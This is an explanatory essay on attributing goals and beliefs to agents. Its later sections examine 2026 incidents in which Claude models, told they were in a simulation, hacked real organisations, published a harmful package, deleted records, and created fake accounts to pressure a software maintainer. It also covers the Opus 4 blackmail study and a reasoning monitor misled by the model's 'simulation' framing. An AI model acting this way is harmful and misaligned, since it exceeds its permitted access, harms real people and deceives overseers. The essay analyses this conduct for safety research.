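- A policy that chooses at random is a mixture of other policies, and its chance of success is an average of theirs. At least one of them must do as well or better, so the random policy is never the only optimal one.

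Under the first construction, an attendant who follows the labels believes that breaking this rule once would destroy all hope. A thermostat can be interpreted in the same way. So finding a goal and beliefs that fit a system perfectly is not evidence that it is an agent. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such artificial interpretations would ever be useful, but they acknowledge that their framework cannot yet rank one attribution above another.

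### The absent-minded driver

McGregor and colleagues show that if an attribution of goals and beliefs to a perfectly optimal system is permissible now, an updated version will be permissible after the next observation. Checking whether the attributed beliefs change sensibly as the system learns therefore cannot rule out any of these attributions.

The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, but when planning it must also assume that it has not yet succeeded. Suppose an attendant has given a patient a drug that works 90% of the time but cannot yet see whether it has worked. A second drug will save the patient if the first one failed and will do nothing otherwise, so the attendant gives it. The attendant may still be 90% sure that the first drug worked, though an onlooker might conclude that the attendant thinks it failed. The second drug makes a difference only if the first has failed,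 so the attendant needs to plan only for that case. Even a perfectly rational agent's actions can therefore be a poor guide to its beliefs.

Even the modified rule can fail when memory is limited. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of the absent-minded driver, a puzzle from decision theory. A driver on a motorway with endless identical exits wants to take the second one, but has no memory and so never knows how many exits have gone by. The driver can only choose a probability *e* of turning off at each exit. Success requires passing the first exit and taking the second, so its probability is (1 − *e*) × *e*. This is highest, at 1/4, when *e* is 1/2. Always turning off and never turning off both guarantee failure.

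Before the first exit, the best policy for a memoryless driver who wants the second exit is therefore to toss a coin at each one. After passing the first exit, a driver who updated their beliefs would conclude that the next exit is the right one, and the best policy would be to turn off for certain. But the driver cannot tell that anything has changed and tosses the coin again, so the updated belief no longer fits the behaviour.

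The trouble can arise even without random choice. In another example from McGregor and colleagues, a system has to use one of its few memory states for an opening move, so it keeps making an error long after the opening is over. They prove that updating does work for any class of agents that can switch from one available policy to another after a particular sequence of events. An agent with too little memory may be unable to do this because it would have to remember the sequence.

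An assessor may wrongly assume that the driver has a normal memory. Suppose the driver passes the first two exits, and the assessor initially thought the second and third exits equally likely to be the goal. An assessor who assumes a normal memory will rule out the second exit. But a memoryless driver who wants the second exit should turn off at each exit with probability 1/2, and so passes the first two 1/4 of the time. One who wants the third should turn off with probability 1/3, and so passes the first two 4/9 of the time. Seeing the driver pass both exits therefore raises the probability that the third is the goal only from 0.5 to 0.64.

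### Evidence that narrows the choice

An attendant who wants to cure the patient and trusts the vial labels treats every labelled vial the same way as one who wants the patient dead and thinks the hospital swaps the labels. An assessor therefore cannot tell the two apart by watching how they handle labelled vials.

Knowing what an agent can perceive helps an assessor infer its goals and beliefs. Baker and colleagues' model could infer so much from a short walk because it included what the student could see at each point. Similarly, nobody comes to believe that a hospital swaps its labels without some cause, such as a notice or a rumour. If the attendant cannot have come across one, the murderous reading becomes much less likely. The assessor still has to guess what the agent believed beforehand and whether it was paying attention.

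The assessor's own view may be limited too. Fukuchi, Osawa and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Self-intention Attributed by Observer*, modelled an observer who could see only the middle of a field. A simulated agent trained to collect pears first moved towards some apples. According to the model, the observer would think the agent wanted apples, until it turned away from them and left the observer's view.

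An assessor can tell apart two attendants who behave alike in the usual situation by watching them in a different one. Suppose each attendant receives an unlabelled vial and has a credence of 0.5 that it holds medicine. The patient has a 0.5 chance of survival if given the vial and a 0.4 chance if not, so the attendant who wants a cure gives it and the other withholds it. The assessor starts at even odds about which attendant this is, and watching a hundred more labelled vials would not change those odds. If each attendant does what suits their goal 95% of the time, watching one unlabelled vial raises the assessor's confidence to 95%.

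An assessor who can intervene can test the liquid in front of the attendant instead of waiting for such a vial. The assessor then knows what the attendant believes about the liquid, so the attendant's next action reveals the goal. The assessor could instead fix the goal by offering a bonus for each survivor that is large enough to outweigh any private wish. An attendant who then withholds a vial labelled "medicine" probably thinks it holds poison.

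None of this rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed interpretation, in which the attendant wants patients to die but always chooses the action that least serves that goal. That attendant gives the unlabelled vial, and gives the liquid after seeing that it is medicine, just as an attendant who wants to cure patients does.

Looking inside an agent offers a different kind of evidence about its goals. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player who has a very strong hand, but whose opponent is playing so confidently that he may have a stronger one. She calls instead of folding, so they compare hands. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter him and expect to lose because of his confidence. We can't tell which from the call alone, but we could if we read the program she follows. If she wants to win, the program estimates her chance of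 winning from her cards and calls if it is above 0.5. If she wants to lose, it estimates that chance from her opponent's behaviour and calls if it is *below* 0.5.

The difficulty is knowing what the parts of a program represent. A variable named "chance of winning" may not track the chance of winning, and a brain has no variable names. Researchers who read beliefs from the internal activity of language models face the same problem.

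Biehl and Virgo show that requiring consistency does little to determine a system's goals and beliefs. They assign a probability distribution to each of the system's internal states. The assignment passes their test if these beliefs follow Bayes' rule as inputs arrive and the system's actions are the best ones given its beliefs and goal. The result does not depend on the system's real surroundings, so a system can pass even when its actions are disastrous. The attendant with the mislabelled vial can therefore pass, as it should be, but the test cannot distinguish the trusting attendant from the one who thinks the labels are swapped. Suppose we know only that reading "medicine" and reading "poison" put an attendant into different internal states. We can interpret the first state as a credence of 0.9 that the vial holds medicine, if the attendant assumes that 90% of labels are right, or as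 a credence of 0.1, if the attendant assumes that 90% are wrong. Both interpretations are consistent if we choose the goal to match.

The assessor's assumptions about what minds are like also matter. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* proposes that each person has a "Mind-space", a mental map of how minds vary, and that placing someone on this map narrows down what they are likely to be thinking. On this account, two observers of the same act may disagree because they place the agent differently or have different maps. An assessor who has worked with an attendant for years has a more accurate prior for malice than 0.01, and may know whether the attendant believes rumours easily.

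Such priors strongly affect the conclusion, so errors in them matter. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. An assessor whose prior is wrong about people from an unfamiliar background can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still accuse the wrong person. Reporting the prior separately lets someone who disagrees with it redo the calculation.

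### Whether there is a fact left to find

When several readings fit all the evidence, one explanation is that only one of them is true and the assessor cannot tell which. Evidence about the past often disappears, but that does not change what happened. The two attendants who agree about labelled vials differ in how they would treat an unlabelled one, in what they have heard about the hospital and in how they would feel if the patient died. Those differences remain even if the attendant resigns before anyone can check. Likewise, the poker player's two programs carry out different calculations even if she plays only one hand.

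McGregor and colleagues prefer to say that there is no further fact. They regard describing a system in terms of goals and beliefs as optional, and see it as a strength of their framework that several such descriptions can apply at once. They contrast this with work on the free energy principle, a theory with roots in neuroscience, where researchers tend to look for a single privileged belief state for each system. Biehl and Virgo point out that the original versions of that theory derive the system's model of the world from its actual environment, so the two cannot differ. Such a theory allows fewer rival interpretations, but it would be hard to use it to describe an attendant who is wrong about how reliable the labels are.

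The argument that there is no further fact is most convincing for the reversed reading. No unlabelled vial, test or bonus could distinguish an attendant who wants cures and chooses well from one who wants deaths and always chooses badly. If the attendant who supposedly wants deaths is also relieved by every recovery, it is hard to say what that wish consists of. The reversed reading looks more like an odd way of describing the same attendant, similar to a thermometer with its scale upside down.

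Armstrong and Mindermann have a good reason to resist this. Someone may want to use the inferred goal without the planner, for example to build a machine that helps the attendant. If that goal were "the patient dies", a machine that pursued it competently would kill the patient. The choice of reading can therefore matter a great deal, but this doesn't show that a hidden fact about the attendant makes one reading true. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves compare the problem to Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is, and they say that the assessor has to bring in an assumption from outside.

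The framework in which every system has many readings also leaves out some of what people mean by belief. McGregor and colleagues note that someone can believe a jar holds seven biscuits without believing that the number of biscuits squared is 49. Their framework cannot represent the difference, because both beliefs describe the same state of the world. It may also be unable to express some facts about intention, because people intend outcomes under particular descriptions. Oedipus, for example, intended to marry Jocasta but did not intend to marry his mother.

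An assessor who only wants to know which outcome an agent intended can often ignore the reversed reading. On that reading, the attendant wants deaths but always picks the option that makes them least likely. The attendant still gives the vial because it makes recovery most likely, so the expected recovery explains the choice on either reading. But if the attendant thinks the labels are swapped, the expected death explains the choice. Evidence can distinguish that attendant from one who trusts the labels, and a single unlabelled vial may be enough.

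## Language models that may have misread their situation

In 2026, Anthropic tested how well several versions of Claude, its family of language models, could attack computer systems. It told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. This information was wrong, like the label that the attendant trusted in the vial example. The models could reach the internet, and they broke into systems belonging to real organisations. They left a long written record of their reasoning, which few human suspects do, but Anthropic still withdrew its July verdict in September.

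### Real systems in a supposed simulation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases, and a longer study, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, added a fourth in September. In each test, the model had to retrieve a piece of hidden information from a fictional company's machine. The instructions set no limits on where it could look, and a configuration error left the internet connection open.

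| Model | What it did | What its reasoning took the target to be |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 outside machines installed, then used one company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted records | Real, but part of the exercise |
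| Internal research model | Broke into a stranger's system after its own target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system, after a fault had stopped it from abandoning the task | Part of the exercise |

Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that its surroundings were real. It needed an email account to publish the package, and to get one it looked for a phone number and the money to pay for it. An exercise of this kind is unlikely to require those steps. Early on, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated, because it did not recognise the security certificates, which were genuine, and took the year shown by the systems, 2026, as a sign of staging. When security companies' scanners installed the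 package, it treated them as scripted actors.

In July, Anthropic concluded that the models had acted on a false but arguably reasonable belief, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September, it conceded that it should not have relied on the models' statements to make such strong claims about their beliefs. It now found two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. In biased reasoning, a model interprets the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on. Anthropic defined recklessness as a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could lead to harm.

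The main evidence of bias came from showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of computer output from the incident without the preceding history. The copies classified 79% of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly described only 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and did not address the question for the rest. The corresponding figures for the internal research model, while it was working out whether its surroundings were real, were 66% and 31%.

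This comparison is a little unfair, because nobody had told the fresh copies that there was no internet access. Suppose a model that has been told this starts out 99% sure that everything it meets is simulated, and then sees something 20 times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. It should still be about 83% sure that it is in a simulation, since 99/(99 + 20) is about 0.83. A fresh copy that starts at 50% should end up about 95% sure that the same thing is real. Both are reasoning correctly. But a second, independent sign of the same strength should leave the first model about 80% sure that the internet is real, and Mythos 5 saw far more than two signs, so trust in the instructions can explain the early part of the run but not all of it.

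Anthropic found no sign that any of the models tried to hide its actions, evade oversight, or pursue a goal beyond its assigned task. An attempt to hide the evidence would have suggested that a model knew its overseers would object. The lack of such an attempt is weaker evidence in the models' favor, because an agent that is merely indifferent to harm may see nothing to hide.

### Mistake, recklessness or intended harm

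The three possible verdicts require different beliefs, so they also predict different reactions when the evidence changes.

| Verdict | Belief it requires | If the target looks more real | If the target looks more simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | The target is simulated, or attacking it is permitted | Stops, if the mistake was about reality | Carries on |
| Recklessness | The target may well be real and off limits | Carries on, at least while some doubt remains | Carries on |
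| Intended harm | Real people may be harmed, and this is a reason to act | Carries on | Loses interest |

Anthropic tested such reactions by changing what the models had just seen at chosen points in the record and rerunning them from there. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs of a real system raised the share of reruns in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of reruns. Signs of a simulation did not significantly change its actions either. An unambiguous statement that the machine was on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package by its original route, although in 22% of reruns it then looked for a simulated way to do so.

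Recklessness fits this pattern best. A mistaken model should have attacked less once it said the target might be real, and a model that wanted to hurt real people should have lost interest when the target looked fake. Mythos 5 entered the company's database on purpose, to find the hidden information, but not because the company was real.

In law, recklessness also requires awareness of the risk, which Anthropic's definition does not mention. There is some evidence that Mythos 5 was aware of the risk. When Anthropic paused the record shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan and asked the model whether its actions could affect real systems, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they could. Almost none did by the time Mythos 5 published the package. If those later answers were sincere, publishing the package looks more like negligence than recklessness. It doesn't clearly amount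 to wilful blindness, because although Mythos 5 neglected to test whether the internet was real, it took no deliberate step to avoid finding out.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. When asked, it said that the company was real in 89% of answers, and that it had permission to enter the company's system in 75%. It took action against the company in about 69% of unmodified reruns, and in 67% when a record was added showing that the business had existed for years. A notice forbidding access cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firmer message from the operator cut it to zero. The model's belief that it had permission therefore seems to have guided what it did. It held this belief carelessly, since it questioned its authority in only 1.5% of reruns and conceded that it had none whenever someone asked who had granted it.

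The internal research model looks best in the original record because it stopped by itself. But when Anthropic reran it from the moment it recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so its restraint may have been luck. When the instructions let it abandon the task without penalty, it did so in every rerun, within four turns of losing its target. Carrying on is weaker evidence of indifference when there is no permitted way to stop.

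### Saying that a scenario is real or a test

Researchers often sort a model's runs by whether it said the scenario was real. In its 2025 study of agentic misalignment, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email. The model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic also asked it to consider whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested.

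In a newer test, Anthropic built a simulation of the 2026 incidents and ran each model through it 150 times. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In every harmful run, the model described the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of the runs where Mythos 5 caused severe harm, it treated the whole environment as simulated. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but treated the people as bots or actors.

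A model that thinks it is in a test may believe that someone is examining its conduct, which gives it a reason to behave well. It may also, or instead, believe that it is in a hacking exercise with imaginary victims, in which case it may see no harm in attacking them. An assessor who records only that the model "knew it was a test" will miss the difference between these beliefs.

Such rates also do not show that the stated belief caused the behavior. They would be the same whether the model attacked because it thought the victims were imaginary or decided to attack first and then described them as imaginary.

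Another incident let researchers compare what models say with what they do. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted a harmful change to public software and created several fake accounts to press the person in charge of that software to accept it. This was plainly an attempt to deceive that person, so the finding of no concealment in the other four incidents doesn't extend to this one.

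Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reconstructed the case in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary the model relied on to remember its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the maintainer. With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still attacked in every run. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

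Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in circumstances where they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models. The models may also have noticed that the reconstruction was a simulation and attacked for that reason, while answering the question as though the story were true. Järviniemi and colleagues left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this comparison because it suspected a simulation too often. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that nothing is real, since Mythos 5 said the same while attacking real people.

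### Why the stated belief may not have guided the act

A model may form its stated belief after making its choice. Mythos 5 acknowledged real effects less and less as its run went on, although the evidence for them was growing. Its errors also all favoured continuing. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that he was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 inferred from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant that the maintainer was himself an AI. Honest confusion should have produced some errors in the other direction.

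Part of this has a more innocent explanation. Much of the models' training takes place in simulated environments, so Anthropic suggests that they may tend to assume that a situation is simulated whenever they are uncertain. A model with this habit could sincerely believe that the maintainer was simulated and still argue badly for it.

Mythos 5's answers also depended on the audience. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when Anthropic described the question as a private note that its operators would not read. When challenged after admitting some possibility of harm, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one case, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. Asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

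Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. For 44 of 234 actions that Mythos 5 took while describing its environment as simulated, the translations suggested that the environment was real. The translations can contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as weak evidence.

The distinction matters for monitoring. A monitoring program that read Mythos 5's reasoning flagged only about 1% of its actions, because the reasoning's references to a simulation led the monitor to treat the situation as one too. When the reasoning was removed, the program flagged about 50%.

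### The belief-action gap

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to measure a model's beliefs without relying on its statements. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small language model from OpenAI, move through a 9 × 9 grid in which it had to collect a key, open a locked door and reach a goal. At every step the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned about it and chose one of four directions. The study covers 200 attempts and 3,194 moves.

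The method works in these steps:

1. Train a program, called a probe, to predict the model's position and the state of the key and door from its internal activity. Treat the probabilities that it gives as the model's belief state.
2. Find the values for each position that best explain the model's moves under the noisy-choice rule, looking one move ahead.
3. Calculate the expected regret of each move, which is how much worse it is on average than the best move for the true position, with each possible position weighted by the belief state.
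4. Split the expected regret into two parts.

In symbols:

expected regret = R + I

R = (highest expected value of any move, given the belief) − (expected value of the move made)

I = (expected value if the agent learned the true state before choosing) − (highest expected value of any move, given the belief)

R is the belief-action gap, the loss from acting against one's own belief, and I is the loss from not knowing more. The attendant reads "medicine" on the vial and has a credence of 0.9 that the label is right. If the attendant could learn the contents before choosing, expected survival would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94. Giving the vial has a value of 0.9, so R is 0 and I is 0.04. Withholding it has a value of 0.4, so R is 0.5 and I is still 0.04. The attendant who gives the vial has no belief-action gap even if it holds poison, because R depends on the attendant's beliefs, not on the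 vial's actual contents.

Okcu and colleagues compared the moves that the model made after reasoning with those it made when they forced it to answer at once.

| Average | All moves, at once | All moves, after reasoning | States new to the probe, at once | States new to the probe, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap, R | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
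| Lack of information, I | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

Reasoning brought the model's moves closer to the best moves given its decoded beliefs, even though those beliefs became less precise. In three cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked the way and still walked into it.

The split between R and I is much less certain than the figures make it look. After reasoning, the probe found the model's exact position only 13% of the time in states left out of its training data. But the model was shown the whole grid, so the apparent lack of information may come from the probe and be the assessor's rather than the agent's. The inferred values are also weak. They predicted 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, when guessing among four directions would get 25%. If the values are wrong, a move that served the model's real preferences will look like a move against its beliefs.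 Okcu and colleagues say that the measurements do not identify the cause of each failure.

Their other experiments bear more directly on stated reasons. They interrupted the model's reasoning and forced it to choose, and found that its preferred move typically settled about halfway through. When the model later wrote that it had decided, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (short pieces of text). Of 682 changes in preference, only 14 came with a change in whether the model described its situation correctly. Much of what it wrote therefore came after the choice. But when the model was less than 70% sure of its eventual move, adding one sentence in favour of its second choice switched its preference every time. A stated belief can therefore influence what the model does next, even if the model first wrote it to justify a choice it had already made.

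### Whether there is an intention to misread

Okcu and colleagues warn that their talk of beliefs and preferences describes measurements and is not evidence of intentionality. A sceptic could go further and argue that a language model has no beliefs or aims, so an assessor has nothing to get wrong. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) considers a version of this objection, that software cannot have goals and that the goal belongs only to its operator. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents. When an agent books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. In an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, hundreds of agents took their goal from another AI agent, so no human operator had supplied it.

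The sceptic's best evidence is that the models' answers are unstable. Late in its run, Mythos 5 almost never acknowledged real effects. Then the system condensed its working notes, as it does when they grow too long, and the rate of acknowledgement jumped to about 40%, though nothing had happened in the outside world to explain the change. A person who believes a building is empty doesn't usually change their mind because they have condensed their notes.

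Levine's reply draws on Dennett's intentional stance, which requires only that an attribution describe and predict behaviour well. We can check whether attributions to language models do this by looking at the 2026 incidents. The July account of Mythos 5, that it attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, implied that strong signs of a real system would keep it from attacking, but they didn't. The account of Opus 4.7, that it thought it had permission, implied that signs of a real company would not change its behaviour but a notice forbidding access would, and both predictions were right. Attributions of belief ordinarily succeed and fail in this way, and neither the company nor its critics could have made these predictions as easily from the models' internal arithmetic.

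The method works less well over many steps. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped at once in 90% of reruns. If it had taken three more turns since the reminder, it stopped in only 40%. An agent with stable beliefs should still know the rules three turns later, so a tendency to continue whatever it has been doing predicts this better than any belief about the rules. People also carry on out of habit after someone has told them to stop, but they are usually still trying to get something done, as Mythos 5 was when it kept looking for the hidden information.
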